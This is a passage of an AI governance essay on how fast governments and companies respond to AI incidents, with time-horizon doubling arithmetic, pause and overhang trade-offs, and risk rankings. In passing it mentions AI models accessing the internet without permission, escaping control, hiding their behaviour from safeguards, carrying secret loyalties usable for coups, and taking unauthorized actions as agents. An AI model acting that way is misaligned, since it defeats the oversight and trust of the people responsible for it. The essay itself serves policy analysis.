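| Pause letter, 2023 | US government | 7 months, for an order on reporting | Under 15 months | None visible | None |
| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | OpenAI | Over 6 months, for open models | Lasting | Probably faster | Less concentrated |
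| Fable jailbreak, June 2026 | Commerce Department | 1 day | 18 days | Little or none on training | Slightly less concentrated for a while |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 16 days after discovery | 2 weeks | A delay of weeks | Little |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | US government | No binding limit on training after nearly 5 months | None yet | None | None |

The fastest responses came from organizations that already controlled the product or had a legal power they could use. Microsoft could change its own chatbot, California could suspend Cruise's permits, and the Commerce Department could stretch its export rules to cover Anthropic. But each measure applied to only one company.

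The length of a lag also depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI's staff noticed the first sign of trouble, forbidden internet access, in late May, roughly eight to ten weeks before the company's pause.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when three things coincide: a problem becomes undeniable, experts have a workable proposal ready, and the politics favor action. He called this a "policy window", and it tends to close quickly, so somebody has to push the proposal through while it is open.

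The treaty that saved the ozone layer is a good example. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought off regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, a UN agency had laid the groundwork for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, so the response lag was two years from the discovery of the hole but thirteen from the first warning.

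Governments took longer to respond to Covid-19, even though it did far more visible harm. They agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and finished it in 2025, without the United States or a way to enforce it.

Such cases suggest five conditions for a warning to lead to an international agreement. AI has never met all of them at once:

| Condition | Chernobyl | AI alarms of 2023 | Hugging Face break-in |
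|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | No | Partly, a network of AI safety institutes |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Mostly predictions, with little to attribute | Yes, OpenAI admitted it |
| Harm across borders | Yes | No | Very little |
| Political alignment | Yes, for a duty to notify | Partly, since the US and China both signed the Bletchley declaration | Weak, since neither signed the Paris Call |
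| A ready solution | Yes | For testing models, but not for a pause | For testing models, but not for limits on training |

In 2023, governments were fairly willing to cooperate, but they had only warnings and a chatbot's rude replies to respond to. By 2026, a real incident had occurred, but the US government preferred voluntary promises. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the politics were never favorable to action at the same time.

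The five conditions come from a handful of famous cases, so they are a rough guide. One of them, political alignment, is also close to the outcome they are meant to explain, because governments that already want the same measure will probably agree to it. The ozone case is more informative because DuPont's substitutes changed what the industry wanted, and political agreement followed. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a reliable way to check that a rival has stopped training, which would make a pause easier to accept.

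The conditions also apply only to agreements between countries. The Commerce Department's June order met almost none of them and took a day.

### The trend in time horizons

METR's time horizons, which rate AI systems by the length of tasks they can complete, give a scale for measuring these lags. Most of the figures below are METR's January 2026 estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

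| Model | Release | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
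| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks | Not comparable |

The doubling time has fallen below its long-run trend of seven months. METR estimated it at 131 days using only models since 2023, and 89 days using only those since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

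The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

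Even a reliable doubling time may not describe progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and success is harder to check.

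*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. This is another reason to read the doublings as a measure of progress on tasks with checkable answers, mainly in software.

### Did any alarm bend the trend?

The horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 3.5 minutes to only 5 in the 14 months after the pause letter of March 2023. That is about half a doubling, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have produced two. The gap between releases of large models is a more likely explanation than the letter, since Google kept training Gemini and OpenAI may not have changed its plans.

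*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the trend then steepened, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 at the start of 2025, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, before then, so the method behind much of this progress was already spreading. Part of the steepening may also come from the scale itself, because Fithian found gains between 2 and 30 minutes unusually easy for AI.

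Another apparent slowdown spans the June order and the summer pauses. The best listed horizon grew from about 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November, so it doubled a little more than once in nine months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have doubled two and a half times. If the 2026 incidents had caused the whole shortfall, they would have delayed progress by almost five months, far longer than any known pause.

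The more likely cause is measurement. METR had changed its tasks, and Opus 4.6's true time horizon might have been 5.3 hours, the bottom of its estimated range. A rise from 5.3 to 27 hours is about 2.3 doublings, which is close to the trend.

A short delay would not show up in these data. A two-week stop changes the expected horizon by about 9%, while the top of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom. Even if those errors partly cancel when METR compares models, the chart records progress only when a new model is released. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the chart cannot show whether it would have come out two weeks sooner without a stop.

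Public models also show only part of what companies can do. A ban on releases could flatten the public trend while research continued, and a training pause might not affect that trend until months later.

Better access does not make a short delay detectable. METR spent months examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Losing two weeks would reduce a year's progress by about 4%, which is too small to detect with such an imprecise estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

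### Converting delays into doublings

The effect of a delay therefore has to come from arithmetic. Dividing its length by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that would normally happen in that period. At 3.6 months per doubling:

| Period | What it is | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | OpenAI's partial training pause | 0.13 | 9% |
| 18 days | Order against Anthropic's models | 0.16 | 12% |
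| 6 weeks | Anthropic's delay in pretraining | 0.38 | 30% |
| 60 days | Shortest wait Amodei proposed | 0.55 | 46% |
| 90 days | Longest wait Amodei proposed | 0.82 | 77% |
| 5 months | Lag before the Chernobyl conventions | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |

The diplomatic response to Chernobyl took five months, which is fast for diplomacy, and reactor designs changed little in that time. In AI, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 70 over the same period. By early December 2026, nearly five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in.

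Calculations for longer lags have to include the slower doubling times of earlier years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and The Next Web reported that its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. ryan_greenblatt gives a doubling time of about 210 days before 2024 and shorter ones for 2024 and 2025. Combining these with METR's 3.6 months for 2026 gives about 11 doublings between the two dates, or roughly a 2,500-fold increase. Using 3.6 months for the whole period would overstate the total at almost 18 doublings.

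These rates fit the measurements fairly well. They imply about nine doublings from GPT-4's release to November 2026, and the rise from 3.5 minutes to 27 hours is also about nine doublings.

Only some of the 11 doublings should count as response lag, because the Act was not a response to a warning about today's models. Legislators amended it after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Counting from then gives about eight and a half doublings, enough for the time horizon to grow more than 300-fold before the Commission could enforce the amended Act.

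### Progress while waiting and progress prevented

Some periods in the table are lags, during which AI kept improving, and others are restrictions that might have held it back. The June order came after a lag of one day, so almost no progress happened while the government was deciding. Customers lost access for the 18 days the order lasted, but it probably prevented far less than 0.16 doublings because Anthropic could keep training.

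OpenAI's case was less favorable. Between the first signs in late May and the start of its pause, there was enough time for half to two-thirds of a doubling in AI progress. The pause then prevented at most 0.13 of a doubling, and less if the work OpenAI continued was also useful. Progress during the lag was therefore at least four times the progress the pause prevented.

One company's pause can have still less effect on the frontier, meaning the best AI that anyone has. The pause can delay the frontier by no more than the company's lead, assuming that other companies neither slow down nor speed up in response. Suppose the leader is one week ahead of its closest rival and stops for two weeks. The rival reaches the next milestone one week later than the leader would have, so the pause delays the frontier by one week. If the lead were two months, the pause would delay the frontier by the full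 two weeks. If the rival stopped instead of the leader, the frontier would not be delayed.

The effect of a permanent slowdown adds up over time, unlike that of a single pause. By the square-root rule used earlier, OpenAI's new monitoring might slow its research by up to 9%. At 9%, OpenAI would lose about a month of progress a year, and after about five months it would have lost more than from the two-week pause. Amodei's proposed wait would also add up, because it would apply to each much stronger model. Each wait would prevent at most 0.55 to 0.82 doublings. If a legislature took two years to adopt the rule, almost seven doublings would happen first at the current pace.

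### Shortening the lag

Governments can prepare much of their response before a warning event. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must have measures against runaway AI research ready in advance, because progress could outpace normal policymaking, and should activate them as evidence emerges. They suggest emergency plans for a loss of control and options for pausing particular research jobs in data centers.

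Agreeing on thresholds in advance saves time because people don't have to debate after each incident whether it is serious enough to act on. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed five levels of severity for a loss of control over AI. IST's *Q&A* (2026) explains that at level 3 several warning signs may appear together, but people can still reverse the situation. At level 4 they may start to lose that ability, perhaps because a system is hiding its behavior or working against its safeguards. A government that wants time to respond should therefore act by level 3, while there is still some doubt about the danger.

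Thresholds could also apply to the pace of research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If a law had required a review at 10%, the company would have gone from 1% to that threshold within five months. Annual reports would be much too infrequent to track such a measure.

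People can still disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. When the evidence is mostly secret, a threshold may lead to an argument about measurement instead of the intended response.

Incident reporting lets people outside a company act sooner, but current rules often require it too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A thief could cause that harm months later in another country,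 where the developer would never see it.

Gomez and colleagues propose that a few kinds of event be reported immediately, whether or not they have hurt anyone: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They borrow the idea from international health rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as a loss of control. The forbidden internet access in late May might have qualified too. If it had, outsiders would have had several weeks to ask questions before the attack.

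Reports help only if someone can act on them. An explicit emergency power, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, could work as quickly as the June order, be easier to defend in court, and also cover training. But Chan and colleagues' warning about favored companies applies most strongly to powers that officials can use within hours, before a court or an outside expert has examined the evidence.

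### The price of false alarms

Rules that take effect before harm occurs will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose one AI incident in a hundred is a sign of serious danger, and a trigger goes off for 90% of the dangerous incidents and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 incidents, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 50. If each alarm stopped a company's training for two weeks, the false alarms would add up to almost two years of lost training time, spread across the industry. One-day stops would add up to about 50 days.

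The June order was arguably a false alarm, since weaker models could write the same attack code. Repeated false alarms would give companies a reason to fight the next order and officials a reason to hesitate. Opponents of the 2023 petition against Bing's chatbot feared a similar effect on the public.

Some triggers would be active all the time, which would make them meaningless as alarms. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on ten incidents and found this problem with psychological harm from chatbots, which affects people in many countries every day. They suggest watching for an unusual change instead, as banks do when fraud losses rise above an agreed level. The same approach might suit unauthorized actions by AI agents, which have become so common in tests that regulators could not treat each one as an emergency. But it requires a baseline, and companies hold most of the data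 needed to set one.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response it triggers. Stopping one training run for three days sets progress back by less than 0.03 doublings, even if it delays the whole frontier, and gives investigators time to read the agents' transcripts. A government could require a three-day stop on weak evidence and ask for stronger evidence before extending it to months or to other companies. If the evidence were still unclear after three days, officials would have to decide whether to let the run resume, and a company with a rival one week behind would press them hard to allow it.

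## How a response to one danger can raise another

Even a justified response to one danger can create another. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American senators and news organizations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The United States responded by greatly expanding its research on defenses against biological weapons. The FBI later concluded that the attacker was a government biodefense researcher.

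### More laboratories after the anthrax letters

Scientists study dangerous microbes in high-containment laboratories. In the United States, they use biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, and BSL-4 laboratories for the most dangerous ones, such as Ebola. The funding figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, and the laboratory counts come from *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

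| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian biodefense funding | $690 million (2001) | $5.4 billion (2008) |
| State public health BSL-3 laboratories | 69 (2001) | 139 (2003) |
| All BSL-3 laboratories registered with the main federal program | 415 (2004) | 1,362 (2008) |
| Working BSL-4 laboratories | 5 (2004) | 7 (2009), with plans for 13 |

Each agency decided for itself how many laboratories it needed, and nobody kept track of the total.

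The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, as the sole attacker. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his care. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a scientific panel found laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. But the Associated Press (2011) reported that the panel did not contradict the FBI's conclusion, and the Department of Justice replied that the case had never rested on science alone.

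If the FBI was right that the attack came from inside biodefense, the country responded by training more people who could carry out another. Officials disagreed about whether this made the country less safe. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) argues that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so adding laboratories necessarily increases the national risk. The White House science office denied that either the risk or the number of laboratories had grown.

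GAO is right that each added laboratory adds risk, but the total risk could still fall if all laboratories became safer. Registered BSL-3 laboratories more than tripled in four years, so the average risk of an accident at each one would have had to fall by about 70% to keep the total risk from rising. Stricter rules did lead about 200 institutions to give up or destroy their most dangerous microbes rather than register them, according to the Congressional Research Service, and this helped. Still, a 70% improvement in four years seems unlikely.

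The risk of another insider attack like the one attributed to Ivins depends more on how many people have access to dangerous microbes than on how many laboratories there are. GAO counted 8,335 people with approved access to the most dangerous microbes in 2004 and 10,365 in 2008, an increase of only 24%. If Ivins was guilty, he was the only such attacker in about 60 years, so the risk from insiders probably rose much less than one would infer from the number of laboratories.

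The research also had benefits. By the time *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* was published, the government had invested about $79 billion in civilian biodefense, and one program had added 11 new products to the national emergency stockpile. The research probably raised the risk of accidents, but it may have reduced the total danger from disease if the new drugs and vaccines would save enough lives in an outbreak. Accident rates at each laboratory would help determine whether it did, but laboratories have reasons not to report accidents.

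Closing nuclear reactors reduced the risk of nuclear accidents but increased air pollution, because coal plants replaced some of the reactors. Several responses to AI dangers could also reduce one risk while raising another.

### One project without outside checks

After a misuse disaster, merging the leading AI companies would leave criminals with fewer models to exploit. It would also give the people who ran the merged project more power than any AI company has now. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by a research nonprofit, attributes this to several changes:

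- Rival companies have the skill and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they would disappear.
- The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- The president could work much more closely with one project than with several.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a few senior officials with exclusive access to superhuman AI could use it to seize power. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. A group whose AI could plan, persuade and hack better than any person would need fewer people to cooperate. Someone could also train the models to be secretly loyal to one leader while appearing to serve the country. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a full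 merger would make impossible.

A single project could be easier to protect from theft because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would probably give it the best protection available. If AI made it easy to build weapons of mass destruction, preventing one theft could matter more than preserving competition. But Forethought points out that foreign spies would try harder to break in if only one project had anything worth stealing, and that a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones.

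The project could be designed to reduce the danger. For example, it could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. But officials could later stop sharing, because a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, doesn't have to keep selling its models to survive.

Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralization would do more harm than good. This depends partly on an estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is far higher might accept more risk of dictatorship in return for less racing. But Barnett and Scher, who think it is far higher, rate the risk of losing control as high under a US national project too. Centralization therefore looks like a bad trade on both views, unless the project could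 slow down without losing to China.

The security argument for a merger is the easiest to test. The government could have its own hackers attack the leading companies and see whether any of them, after a year of help, could keep out a foreign intelligence service. If three could, most of that argument would disappear. Researchers could also train a secret loyalty into a test model and measure how often auditors find it, which would show how much a single project would lose by having fewer outsiders examine its models.

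### What builds up during a pause

Supporters of a pause want time to fix misalignment. Critics reply that chips and better algorithms would accumulate during the pause, and that developers would use them all at once when it ended. They call this accumulated potential an "overhang".

Suppose that developers' chips double every year, and that better algorithms also double what each chip can achieve. The largest possible training run then becomes four times as powerful every year. If a two-year pause stops larger training runs, the size of the jump afterward depends on what else it stops:

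| What keeps improving during the pause | First training run afterward, compared with the last one before |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 16 times as powerful |
| Chips or algorithms, but not both | 4 times as powerful |
| Neither | No more powerful |

Even the 16-fold jump only takes developers to where they would have been without a pause. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to think that the delay might disappear after the pause and that people would have fewer intermediate models to learn from, but not that a pause would bring dangerous AI sooner. The race could also be closer afterward, because weaker companies would have had two years to catch up with the leader's best model.

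*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that limiting computing power alone would not stop algorithms from improving. If the limit also has a fixed end date, developers who expect no extension can spend the last months preparing to start quickly once it ends. Finke suggests raising the limit gradually, which would break one large jump into smaller ones and let people test the models from each step before the next.

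The overhang might also be smaller than in the example. Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from better models, so a credible two-year pause would probably reduce their orders. Researchers would find it harder to improve algorithms if they could not test them in large training runs.

Safety work is the main reason to accept an overhang. If researchers learned during the pause how to detect hidden aims in a model, a 16-fold jump afterward could be safer than a fourfold jump without that knowledge. But some kinds of misalignment may appear only in models more capable than the ones researchers could study during the pause.

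OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were too short and too narrow to test these claims. A longer pause would be more informative if companies reported their chip orders and researchers could check whether algorithms developed on small models also worked on large ones. The most useful evidence would be a safety method that researchers developed on older models and that then worked on a stronger model they had not seen.

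A pause by one country could also give the lead to another. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept its pace, a six-month American pause would reduce that lead to one month, and a one-year pause would put China five months ahead. But China might slow down too if its developers depend on learning from new American models.

Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could use its lead to stop first and then negotiate a wider halt before China caught up. By stopping first, it would give up enough to show that it took the danger seriously. Seven months is a short time for such negotiations, since even the much less demanding Chernobyl conventions took five months. If the lead were smaller, the two countries would probably have to stop at the same time.

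### Models for defenders

Giving strong models to defenders can also help attackers, because finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. The repair itself can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack organizations that have not yet updated.

Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to 12 companies, and the number of approved organizations later grew to about 160. If each had a 1% chance per year of letting a criminal or foreign spy use the model, the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be about 11% with 12 organizations and about 80% with 160. GAO applied the same reasoning to laboratories. The reasoning has the same limitation here, because it counts leaks but not the attacks that the other organizations prevent.

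Anthropic can at least reverse leaks of this kind by cutting off the customer. Attackers may also get a similar model from another developer within months, whatever Anthropic does. In that case, restricting access would mostly leave defenders less time to repair their software before the attacks began.

The argument is weaker for biology because, as Barnett and Scher point out, biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. Wide access therefore seems reasonable for models that find software flaws but far riskier for models that can help design a virus.

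Developers could count the serious software flaws that defenders repaired before anyone exploited them, and compare that number with the number of attacks that came from accounts meant for defense. The same comparison would be useless for a pandemic, because the first failure could kill millions of people.

### Threatening a rival's data centers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes how countries could deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. Each would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that came too close to that goal, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

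If both sides believed the threats, both would slow down. But sabotage works only before the rival succeeds, so a government unsure of its rival's progress would have a reason to attack early. The rival might not be able to tell a limited attack from the start of a war, especially if its armed forces used the same data center. Barnett and Scher therefore rate the risk of war as high in this scenario, even though they rate the risk of losing control lower than in a race.

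They also note that deterrence requires each project to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, but open enough for rival governments to monitor and damage it. A single national project with excellent security could therefore weaken deterrence, because China might be unable to see what the project was doing and assume the worst. Forethought suggests that merging American projects could provoke China to blockade Taiwan to slow American AI.

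Supporters can answer that a country that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance would consider sabotage even if no one had adopted it as a policy. Governments could make a war less likely by telling each other in advance which activities would provoke one and by building data centers far from cities. Cyberattacks don't always lead to war. The one that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010 did not start a war at the time, though the dispute continued, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran in 2026.

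Governments could check their past estimates of rivals' AI abilities against the models those rivals later released. If the estimates were often wrong by six months, sabotage would be a very dangerous policy, because the American lead is only about seven months.

### Staged and hidden incidents

If restrictions depend on whether incidents occur, some people will want to cause incidents and others will want to hide them. Finke considers an agreement that would relax its limits on AI after a period without incidents, and warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. It might be hard to tell such an incident from an ordinary crime, since 211 of the 370 AI incidents that one database counted in 2025 involved malicious actors.

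The anthrax letters may be a precedent, because they show how someone can benefit from the response to an attack. According to the Department of Justice, Ivins had a professional motive, because his vaccine research of more than 20 years was close to failing in the summer of 2001. Within months of the attacks, regulators approved a troubled anthrax vaccine he had been working on, although it had not met the original potency standard. He also received an award for his anthrax work. This is the government's account, and Ivins never stood trial.

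In AI, a competitor might have the most to gain. Amazon's report of a flaw led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little reason to hurt the company, but a rival could report a flaw to provoke a similar order. Officials could guard against this by having independent experts reproduce a flaw before acting on it, and by asking who paid for the research.

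Hiding an incident is easier than staging one. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment in a high-containment laboratory. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing. Doctors identified the disease in April, but the university broke the law by not reporting it. About a year later, a watchdog group found the case by chance in records it had obtained under a Texas open-records law. The university then had to stop its research on the most dangerous microbes and pay a record $1 million fine.

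GAO lists reasons laboratories might stay silent, including bad publicity, embarrassment, and fear of losing funding or having their research suspended. Texas A&M also disputed what it had to report. Blood tests had suggested that several workers were exposed to another dangerous microbe, but the university decided an exposure counted only if the worker became ill. AI companies could make a similar argument under laws that mostly require reports of incidents that have already caused harm.

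Suppose that reporting an incident would cost an AI company $10 million in delayed training, and that a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. If discovery would bring the same delay plus a fine, the fine would have to exceed $40 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which at the same chance of discovery would make reporting cheaper only if it cost less than $250,000. However, lawsuits and a damaged reputation would add to the cost of hiding an incident.

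A company can also legally avoid bad news by monitoring its models less closely. Monitoring uses computing power and can reveal problems that force the company to stop. Regulators could require a minimum level of monitoring and have outside evaluators check the records.

They could also make reporting less risky for companies. GAO discusses the system for aviation incidents, in which investigators study mistakes without blaming any one person. An AI regulator could promise not to fine companies that report quickly. If it also promised not to stop their training, it would receive even more reports, but it could not act on the most serious ones.

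## Ranking risks when disasters change the takeoff

A response that reduces one danger and increases another can change which danger ranks first. The example below is invented, and none of its numbers is an estimate of a real risk. Suppose that the takeoff has a 20% chance of being unipolar and an 80% chance of being multipolar:

| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this takeoff | 20% | 80% |
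| Risk of a misalignment catastrophe | 20% | 5% |
| Risk of a misuse catastrophe | 2% | 12% |

A danger's total risk is the sum of its risks in each takeoff, each multiplied by the chance of that takeoff. The total is 8% for misalignment (4% from each takeoff) and 10% for misuse (0.4% plus 9.6%), so someone who treats polarity as exogenous would rank misuse first.

In this version of the example, misuse can affect polarity. In half of the multipolar futures, criminals use AI in an attack that falls far short of a catastrophe but is bad enough to be a warning event. After half of these attacks, governments merge AI development into one project that no rival can match. That moves 20% of all futures from multipolar to unipolar, so 40% end up unipolar and 60% multipolar. The total risk from misalignment rises to 11%, and the risk from misuse falls to 8%.

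The ranking has reversed, although the estimated danger of each kind of takeoff has not changed. The combined risk has also risen, from 18% to 19%.

The example assumes that a project founded in a panic is as dangerous as any other single project. If alarmed officials were careful enough to halve the misalignment risk in the merged projects, total misalignment risk would be 9% and would still rank first.

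### Two ways to assign the blame

One accounting rule assigns each catastrophe to its final cause, which gives the totals of 11% and 8%. For example, if a merged project loses control of its AI, that counts as a misalignment catastrophe, whatever led to the merger.

Another rule assigns any change in risk to the event that caused it. The merged projects carry 4 percentage points of misalignment risk, but 1 of those points would have existed even if development had stayed multipolar. The attacks that led to the mergers therefore added 3 points. Moving those points from misalignment to misuse reverses the ranking again:

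| Method | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the effect of attacks on polarity | 8% | 10% |
| Include it, and count by final cause | 11% | 8% |
| Include it, and assign the added risk to the attacks | 8% | 11% |

An engineer needs the count by final cause to decide what a merged project must guard against. A government also needs to know what AI-assisted attacks could lead to when it decides how much to spend on preventing them.

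Neither count measures how much risk a funder could remove. Ending all misuse, including the smaller attacks, would leave only the original 8% risk from misalignment, removing 11 of the 19 points. Solving misalignment completely would leave the 8% risk from misuse, so the two dangers are tied by this measure, at 11 points each. The reductions add up to more than 19 because the 3 disputed points require both an attack and a misaligned AI, so preventing either one removes them.

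Partial measures can help much less. Preventing the smaller attacks without making a misuse catastrophe less likely would remove only 1 point, because it would also lead to fewer mergers, and mergers reduce misuse.

### Changing the response

The result depends heavily on how often an attack leads to a merger. Each 10-point increase in that chance adds 0.6 points to misalignment risk and subtracts 0.4 points from misuse risk, so the ranking changes at 20%. The table also includes a pause, which is assumed to halve both risks in a multipolar future.

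| Response to the attacks | Misalignment | Misuse | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting response | 8.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| 10% lead to a merger | 8.6% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 20% lead to a merger | 9.2% | 9.2% | 18.4% |
| 50% lead to a merger | 11.0% | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| 50% lead to a merger and 50% to a pause | 10.5% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| All lead to a pause | 7.0% | 7.6% | 14.6% |

If each of the six steps between an attack and a single national project had an 80% chance of happening, about 26% of attacks would lead to a merger, and misalignment would rank first. If each had a 70% chance, only about 12% would, and misuse would rank first. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely enough to tell 70% from 80%.

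The ranking is just as fragile when every attack leads to a pause. Misuse then leads by 0.6 points, but an overhang could cancel the pause's benefit for misalignment, which would then return to 8% and rank first.

If every attack leads to a pause that halves both risks, the attacks reduce misalignment risk by 1 point. Assigning changes to their source means subtracting that point from misuse's total, which falls to 6.6%, and adding it back to misalignment's, which returns to 8%. A danger that gives useful warnings can therefore rank below one that gives none, even if the first causes more catastrophes.

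The choice of response also affects the combined risk more than it affects the ranking of dangers. Switching from mergers after half of the attacks to pauses after all of them would cut the combined risk from 19% to 14.6%, a reduction that the ranking alone would not show.

### Scenarios, stories and diagrams

Many policy analyses avoid these complications by assuming a particular scenario. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments strongly support cooperation and play a major part in AI development. They then ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They write that governments may want such an agreement if the risks become more apparent, but they do not analyze how likely that is.

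The assumption suits their purpose because most of the methods they describe need years of research, so engineers have to start before anyone knows whether political support will come. But a fixed scenario doesn't show how likely a disaster is to bring it about. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers separately within each of their four scenarios, so those scenarios have the same limitation when used for ranking.

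A branching story can include how people respond to a warning event. In *AI 2027*, after the discovery that a model is misaligned, the race continues in one ending and slows in the other. In the slower ending, the president also uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, the leading developer, so the same warning event both slows development and concentrates it. The story can explain how this might happen, but readers still need to know how likely each response is.

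Causal diagrams can represent more possibilities. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project drew the disputed claims behind arguments about AI risk as boxes joined by arrows. A user can change the probability in one box and see how the final risk changes.

The arrows in such a diagram normally cannot form a loop, because a probability would then depend on itself. Modelers can avoid loops by giving each box a date, so that polarity in 2027 affects the chance of an attack in 2028, which affects polarity in 2029. But the diagram then grows very quickly. If each year can bring either no warning event or a warning event followed by one of three responses, five years have 1,024 possible histories.

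### What forecasters expect from a warning event

Another approach is to ask people how a future event would change their estimate of the risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 skeptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement.

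Skeptics and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The initial median estimate was 0.10% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

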